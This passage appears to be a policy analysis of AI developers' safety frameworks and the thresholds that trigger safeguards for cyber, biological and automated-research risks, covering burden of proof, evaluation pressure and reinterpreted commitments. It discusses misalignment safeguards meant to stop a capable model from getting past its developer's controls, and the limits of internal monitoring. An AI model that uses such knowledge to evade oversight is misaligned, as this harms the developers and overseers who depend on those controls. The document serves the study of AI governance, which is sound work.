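In April 2026 Google also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. They cover biological and other weapons, and models that might evade human control, but not cyberattacks.

### Waiting for the event

Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is an event. It is met when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. Google has a good argument for relying on its own records to tell whether this has happened. It does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does to speed up AI research with a model, whereas people seeking dangerous help with weapons may try harder than its testers do.

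"Substantially" is vague, however. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a figure that all three leading developers might accept: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold already refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months". Anthropic's requires a doubling, which the company defines as two years' progress in one. At their minimums, the proposal and Anthropic's threshold both represent a gain of twelve months over trend, since five times the usual rate for three months brings fifteen months' progress and double the rate for a year brings twenty-four.

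Outsiders can check this trigger with published scores. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scored 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks, 16 points more than a model from 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. The gain over those 134 days was about seven months of progress more than the trend would have produced, short of the twelve extra months that both companies' thresholds imply.

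The scores do not show what caused the acceleration. A jump in computing power could produce it as easily as automated research, though Anterola and colleagues argue that fast progress might justify extra safety measures whatever the cause. The trigger is also met only after the company has the faster research and a new model to speed it up further. A company could delay a release to keep its measured rate down, so the proposal may need auditors who can see models before launch.

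### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model met the higher "Critical" threshold in September 2026. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model meets if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

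If researchers show that a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used server software without human help, the model qualifies for OpenAI's High rating. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, somebody must still work out how many more attacks would succeed and what they would cost. If software makers used similar models to fix most of the flaws before attackers reached them, the added harm might be small. The model would then meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, a possibility that Anterola and colleagues also point out. Another model could meet only Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that made phishing messages slightly more convincing could do enormous damage over millions of attempts, even if it never automated an attack from start to finish.

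A developer may also have no threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy left its cyber threshold undecided, and version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Two months later, testers ran two new models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber trigger for its model's higher score to meet. OpenAI's wording may also change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

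### Estimating the harm in dollars

Anterola and colleagues try to put different companies' thresholds on one scale. For each type of attack, they define

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

They add this up over ten types of attack and multiply the total by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, 2 when the weights are public, and far lower when only vetted customers have access.

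For ransomware attacks on large companies, the model starts from 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A system as capable as Mythos Preview then adds 5,000 attempts. Mythos completed 60% of simulated attacks, so the researchers assume that 60% of the added attempts succeed, which gives $12 billion of added harm. They do this for all ten types and get $67.9 billion a year.

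| Type of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Public weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. To bring the totals below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That target gives researchers something to measure, such as how often attackers get past identity checks, break a model's refusals or take over a legitimate customer's account.

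The paper states that its parameters are illustrative. It sets the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs so that the baseline adds up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. No measurements support the release factors. The calculation also counts only the extra attempts. In the phishing row, the model adds 16 million attempts and $19.2 billion of harm, but if it also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, it would add another $16 billion.

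The result for public access holds under each of the following changes separately, but not under all of them together. At the bottom of the baseline range, it is still $13.6 billion. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, but even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, $18.25 billion would remain. The 60% success rate is less certain. When the researchers instead multiply the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%. If defenders cancel the harm from common attacks and the success rate is 8.4%, about $2.8 billion remains. Starting from the lowest baseline as well reduces that to roughly $0.6 billion.

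Expected harm in this form would also make a poor trigger, because it hardly distinguishes one model from another. A model that completes none of the simulated attacks still has an expected harm of $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and similar crimes, which the simulation does not test for. Models that could not carry out the attack at all would have met a $1 billion trigger.

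For cyber, Anterola and colleagues propose that a model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. This trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. Testers must use fixed software around the model, a fixed number of runs and a fixed limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The limit matters because models complete more of the attack when they can process more text, and this improvement shows no sign yet of levelling off.

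The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that they don't act on a fluke, but with the interval they chose, one success is always enough. A model that completes 2% of its attempts would meet the trigger 18% of the time with 10 runs and 87% of the time with 100, so the number of runs is in effect part of the threshold. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs, and GPT-5.5, which had two, would not have met the trigger. The researchers preferred zero because they would have to justify any other figure.

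### The studies that biology lacks

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons, even if it counts deaths instead of dollars. There are records of cybercrime attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the casualties are hypothetical. Any figures would be expert judgement with no data to check them against.

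Anterola and colleagues therefore model only the chance of success. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. If novices already managed the planning stage 80% of the time, even a perfect adviser on planning would raise their overall chance by only a quarter. Help matters far more at the stages where most attempts fail, which at present are obtaining materials, preparing the agent and delivering it. Multiplying the chances this way can understate the danger when an attacker has several routes through a stage and needs only one to work.

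Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where leading models already score near the top. The studies that come closest to covering the whole process have gaps. A 2024 RAND study included a control group with only internet access, but it judged entire attack plans, so it could not show at which stage a model helped. Anthropic's trials cover most of the process, but outsiders cannot replicate them, and their results have been inconclusive. Researchers have collected expert estimates for each stage of cyberattacks, but biology has no equivalent that covers the full process, uses an explicit baseline, and takes a form that several companies accept.

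Anterola and colleagues describe the study that would fill this gap. Specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence would estimate a range for how much a model raises an attacker's chances at each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges. The trigger might be met if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios and the model helped at the stages where attempts now fail. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the method. Under this kind of trigger, a laboratory study of one of the difficult stages could change the decision, but another quiz about planning could not, however well a model did on it.

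## Judging whether the evidence meets the trigger

However carefully a developer words a trigger, the people who test a model against it may conclude that the model is below the trigger, that it is above it, or that they cannot tell. The last conclusion is right in the gray zone, where the evidence can't show whether the risk is low or high. A commitment that covers only clear findings leaves the developer free to choose what to do there.

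### Why passing a test proves so little

Anthropic calls the quick tests described earlier "rule-out" tests in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. They are reassuring only when a model fails them. A "rule-in" test is demanding enough that a model has probably crossed the threshold if it passes. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests because rule-in tests are much harder to run and usually need human participants.

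Opus 4's results on biological weapons were mixed:

| Test | Marks that Anthropic set | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to people with only the internet | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above, like the previous model |
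| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, give or take 13 points, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, give or take 13 points. The ratio of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. If those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds.

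The upper line may also have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times a score of 25% is 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the line, and the trial could only have ended in "below" or "cannot tell".

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models that might be near a trigger, with these results:

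| Verdict | Models | Of which dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 300 | 3 |
| Cannot tell | 600 | 120 |
| Above | 100 | 90 |

As in the earlier worked example, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and responding, which we assume removes the danger, causes a loss of 10. A developer that responds unless it can rule out danger responds to 700 models and misses 3 dangerous ones, for a total loss of 7,300. A developer that responds only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous responds to 100 models and misses 123 dangerous ones, for a total loss of 13,300. If each response causes a loss of 40 instead, the totals are 28,300 and 16,300, and waiting for proof becomes the better policy.

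Both developers treat the "below" and "above" models identically, so their results differ only because of the 600 models that nobody could classify. Each of these has a 20% chance of being dangerous, which justifies any response with a downside of less than 20. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the response. A filter that is easy to add makes sense unless the developer can show that the model is safe, while a long pause needs either stronger evidence or a much larger potential harm.

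The burden of proof also affects who wants more research. A developer that must take precautions until it can rule out danger has a reason to pay for a study that might show its model is safe. If it may instead carry on until someone shows danger, it gains nothing from the study and might have to give up a launch. The burden of proof also determines which research results would change the decision. Once a developer has applied safeguards as a precaution, a finding of danger would just support keeping them, and it would need convincing evidence of safety to remove them.

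Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a case that a new model was unlikely to reach any threshold. Anthropic had to identify the likely ways of causing harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic warned that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

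OpenAI leaves more to discretion. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests but also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The framework's rules for these verdicts include no default for an inconclusive deep dive. In July 2025 OpenAI nevertheless chose the cautious course that Anthropic's policy would have required for ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

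### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, it judged the model far enough below that threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but noticed improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to put the safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use.

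Some of the outside experts who tested the next model, Opus 4, reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Other experts found that it substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic launched the model with the safeguards on.

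The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and gave vetted organisations exemptions for legitimate work. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, under a standard it had narrowed earlier that month. One control limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

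Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 but without ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two long virology tasks, between the rule-out and rule-in marks on both. But its ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70, and Deloitte's experts found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. So a score between the two marks did not automatically trigger the safeguards, and Anthropic had to weigh all the tests together.

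Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests the following month. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests could not rule out that possibility either. Few developers had run tests with people. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a human uplift trial, and that was the planning trial.

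### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. In February 2026 it described the results as ambiguous, without naming the trial. The largest published trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), fits that description. The research organisation Active Site ran it with money from funders including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers.

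The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

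Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant.

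So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling of the odds of success on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with models than without.

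Both intervals end at 2.62, below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable in its planning trial. Karnofsky's trigger, however, is a better than 10% chance that a novice succeeds. If the true success rate with models were 10%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed about 11% of the time, so the result does not confidently rule out that rate. Both comparisons are imperfect. Anthropic's figure was for written plans, and this trial used harmless substitute tasks, with their usual limits, though a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and far more determination.

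The models the participants used were also soon out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new one before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, part of a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in the transcripts that wrong advice from the models was one cause of the novices' failures. The models had often made errors such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and Hong and colleagues had also seen many such errors in the DNA assembly task. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers, so the delay matters more than it would if novices had failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, which better advice would not help much.

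*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Researchers still disagree about how much of that advantage would carry over to a laboratory. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

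According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It did not need such evidence to keep its own safeguards, because it had accepted the burden of proof. But the other companies and governments it had hoped to persuade had not agreed to act when the risk was uncertain, and Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made for a weak case to outsiders.

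### Pressure to find models below the threshold

Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, as it expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs. Its next thresholds covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it expected to have to protect these models against theft by states. Karnofsky, who was advising the company on its policy, saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

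Karnofsky reports enormous pressure at Anthropic to declare that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track. People there knew that the opposite finding could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from one company pausing. Karnofsky still does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky is one insider, and led the revision that dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, which gave him a reason to stress the old policy's drawbacks. But employees seldom volunteer that their company's safety judgements are under pressure, so his report of pressure is more credible than his defence of the company's calls.

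The prospect of a disruptive response can distort measurement even if nobody lies. When the evidence is ambiguous, somebody has to decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, which tests to count, where to set the pass mark and whether a surprising score reflects a flaw in the test. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these choices. If one verdict would halt the company's main work, its employees will tend to make the choices that avoid that verdict.

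Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 include a possible example. Many of the model's answers scored above the lower mark on two of the six computational tasks used for the higher biological threshold. Anthropic noted that models could do well on some of the tasks by looking up published results, and concluded that it could confidently rule out the higher threshold. But it did not accept a planning score on the safe side of the line as enough to rule out the ASL-3 threshold. Pressure could explain why Anthropic treated the two thresholds differently, but so could an honest assessment of a model that was near the lower threshold and far from the higher one. An outside expert also thought the model was unlikely to give other experts much help with new weapons.

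Pressure weakens a cautious default but does not necessarily make it worse than waiting for proof. In the example of 1,000 models, where each response counts as a loss of 10, suppose pressure turns half of the "cannot tell" verdicts into "below". The developer that acts unless it can rule out danger then loses 10,300 instead of 7,300, still less than the 13,300 that the developer that waits for proof loses. The two developers would lose the same amount only if pressure turned every "cannot tell" verdict into "below".

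### Keeping the verdict honest

Developers could separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the launch. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer did both, though they had to share their decision with the board before launching. In the online discussion of *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy. Another reader replied, correctly, that the two officials only approve or reject a report arguing that the model is below the threshold, but doing so amounts to judging whether the model is below it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the company's leadership can override it.

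Separation would not relieve the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because assessors would still know what would follow from their verdict. Blinding can help with part of the problem. In the laboratory trial, Active Site lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended but before its analysts knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the mark to favour either result. A developer could similarly have outside graders score a mix of answers from old and new models, and settle disputes about the pass mark before revealing which model gave each answer.

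A graded response makes less depend on any one verdict. Suppose the full response causes a loss of 40, as it might if it meant a long delay, while a lighter one causes a loss of 5 and prevents 70% of the harm. Using the lighter response in the gray zone and the full one only for models above the trigger gives a total loss of 10,900 for the 1,000 models, compared with 28,300 for applying the full response to both groups and 16,300 for waiting for proof. The ASL-3 safeguards worked somewhat like this, because Anthropic could apply them without stopping a launch and remove them later. A graded response requires a lighter measure that works, and Anthropic did not think it had one against theft by states. It also makes it easy for a developer to stay with the lighter measure as evidence of danger grows, unless the commitment sets a date for reviewing the verdict.

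In 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce the pressure by weakening the link between its findings and any fixed consequence. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its view of the overall level of risk. Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest in these reports. But in the earlier worked example, a commitment kept 90% of the time was worth 1.19 units per model even when pressure suppressed half of the test's warnings. Without the commitment, an undistorted test would be worth more only if the developer acted on more than 45% of its warnings.

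Outsiders could also judge whether the evidence meets the trigger. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, and suggest that people might trust tests by government institutes or independent organisations more. Anthropic's new policy requires outside experts to review some Risk Reports publicly, with little or nothing redacted, although its models did not yet require this in February 2026. These experts can criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but they don't decide whether a model may launch. Karnofsky adds that impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

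Independent assessors would have less reason to misrepresent the evidence, but they could still find that it doesn't clearly show whether the trigger has been met. Active Site's researchers registered their plan in advance and did not know which group they were assessing, yet they still could not settle the question. A developer that leaves the decision to outside assessors therefore also has to agree beforehand what it will do if they cannot tell.

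## Vague wording and later reinterpretation

A developer can agree in advance what to do about every possible verdict and still loosen its commitment later by changing what the words mean. It may leave a key term undefined until it has to decide whether the term applies to a model, narrow a requirement just before the requirement applies, or accept an easier test than the trigger calls for. It may also put off writing a threshold and then stop mentioning it. None of this has to be dishonest, and some of the changes described below may have been improvements. But a researcher who spent a year on a study designed around the old wording can find that the result no longer affects any decision.

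### Terms left undefined

To apply its High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI has to decide what counts as a bottleneck to scaling attacks and how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target must be. It had to do so for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

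The choice of skills was reasonable, but nobody outside the company could have derived it from the threshold, which doesn't mention consistency. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be High. On the test associated with consistency, in which models try to break into web applications, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If OpenAI judged consistency by this test, it put two nearly identical results on opposite sides of the threshold. But the newer model did much better in simulated networks, where it solved 80% of the scenarios and the older one solved 53%.

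OpenAI's defence is that it doesn't rely on scores alone. It considers passing the three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out the capability. In this case, at least, it used its discretion cautiously.

The biology threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model would have to enable to make a weapon, and researchers would need that number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review written when the framework came out in April 2025, points out that the threshold could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. A study would need about 30,000 participants to test for 0.01%, compared with 29 for Karnofsky's figure of 10%.

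### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misuse by people and against misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer never intended. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", when OpenAI's own staff use the model widely. The concern is that a model good at hacking could get past OpenAI's controls.

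OpenAI did not treat this requirement as applying to GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in a note in the system card, published on the day of release, that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous. It wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous.

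The framework does mention autonomy, but in the column that describes the risk, not in the one that lists the safeguards. The two readings have different consequences:

| | High cyber capability is enough | Long-range autonomy is needed too |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the framework | The safeguards column states no other condition | The risk column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" autonomy |
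| If the model clearly lacks autonomy | OpenAI makes that argument in a safeguards report | OpenAI needs no report |
| If nobody can tell | OpenAI needs other safeguards | It depends on who bears the burden of proof |

In OpenAI's favour, the framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and the risk in question involves both capabilities. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in some other category. But OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that can show its protection against a misaligned model is good enough, which suggests that a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement rather than a reason to skip it. Under this reading, OpenAI would have had to write the argument down and have its Safety Advisory Group assess it. It could not have relied instead on its monitoring of internal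 use, which does not run in real time, because it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would be inadequate for such a report.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Neither Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, nor the blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

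The best evidence on whether the wording was ambiguous supports OpenAI. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework unclear on whether long-range autonomy was the crucial capability for these safeguards. The reviewer considers OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and had no reason to make excuses for it. But the same review makes OpenAI's timing harder to defend, because it shows that a careful reader could see the problem in April 2025. OpenAI addressed it only with the first model for which the stricter reading would have required anything. It promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but in August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described changes to the framework as work to come.

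Anthropic narrowed a requirement at a similar moment. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The new version no longer required the ASL-3 security standard to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic still summarised the standard as high protection against "non-state attackers", which an outsider would probably take to include a disgruntled engineer. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since a company has to trust some people to run its models. But because Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a drafting mistake or weakened the standard to one it could meet.

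### Easier tests in place of the real one

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and no threshold. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

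A substitute test without a pass mark cannot show that a model lacks a capability. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 64% for its predecessor, but the framework provides no standard for judging whether 77.3% is high or low. Outside evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company, but the US government's testing centre saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

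A further difficulty is that OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and High cyber capability overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to do everything needed for severe harm, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. A model can earn the High cyber rating by automating attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating partly because it could not rule this out. Long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, but the two abilities are similar enough that doubt about one should carry over to the other. OpenAI was cautious when unsure about cyber capability but carried on when unsure about autonomy. thezvi praises the first decision and objects to the second on the same principle, that a developer that can't rule out a capability should assume the model has it.

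Anthropic has also used a substitute test for its threshold on automated research. In version 2.2, it set the threshold at a model that could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. At first, Anthropic did not have to test for this directly. It would consider the threshold ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model passes, the test can't show whether it is a capable programmer's assistant or a replacement for a researcher.

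Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, scored near the top on most of Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold. In the model's system card, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

People who work with a model every day probably know more about this than a benchmark can show, and they were unanimous. However, they were employees judging their own company's product, and the policy did not specify how many of them had to disagree for the model to meet the threshold. thezvi reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic's improvised way of clearing the model but gave the company credit for its openness. Calvin answered that the criticism applied at least equally to OpenAI's decision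 about autonomy.

### A new threshold for automated research

Nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold. Version 2.2 had two levels for automated research: the entry-level researcher and a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Version 3.0 has only the doubling of pace described earlier, measured against progress in 2018–2024. Anthropic in effect removed the lower level, because it had previously used that measure for the higher one, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

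Under the earlier policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from models with misaligned goals and how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits at the new threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments. It recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" about safety at that point, but does not commit to providing one on its own.

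Anthropic's general reason for specifying less about future levels is that specifying them in advance was "overly rigid". Williams and Freund expect its regular Risk Reports to include some of the analysis that the affirmative case would have contained. Anthropic had published about 50 pages on the risk of sabotage alongside Opus 4.6. The practical loss may therefore be small for now. The change does affect researchers, because a study of whether a model can do a junior colleague's job no longer addresses a criterion in Anthropic's policy.

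Later figures illustrate the difference between the two wordings. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Under the old wording, someone would have to decide whether leading work under supervision counts as automating it. A model could also lead a quarter of the work by doing part of everyone's job without fully automating anyone's.

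The new wording defines the threshold by speed. If Claude leads 26% of the work, that work takes no human time, and nothing else changes, the same staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. The true speed-up may be lower because supervision takes time and many experiments have to wait for computing power regardless of staff numbers. On this rough calculation, Claude's share could rise from under 1% to 26% in six months and Anthropic would still be well short of its threshold, with no lower research threshold before it.

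### Cyber, from deferred to dropped

A developer can't break a promise about a threshold it hasn't written yet. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards. It committed to consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and recording important results. It would then set the threshold and safeguards in a future version. It hoped to publish updates about every six months.

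Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the category from version 3.0 without resolving the deferral. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think the risk was unlikely to be catastrophic. They also note that cyber had never been a formal category, so Anthropic did not withdraw a safeguard it had promised. The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic is its earlier warning, in version 2.2, that by the time models reached these capabilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities.

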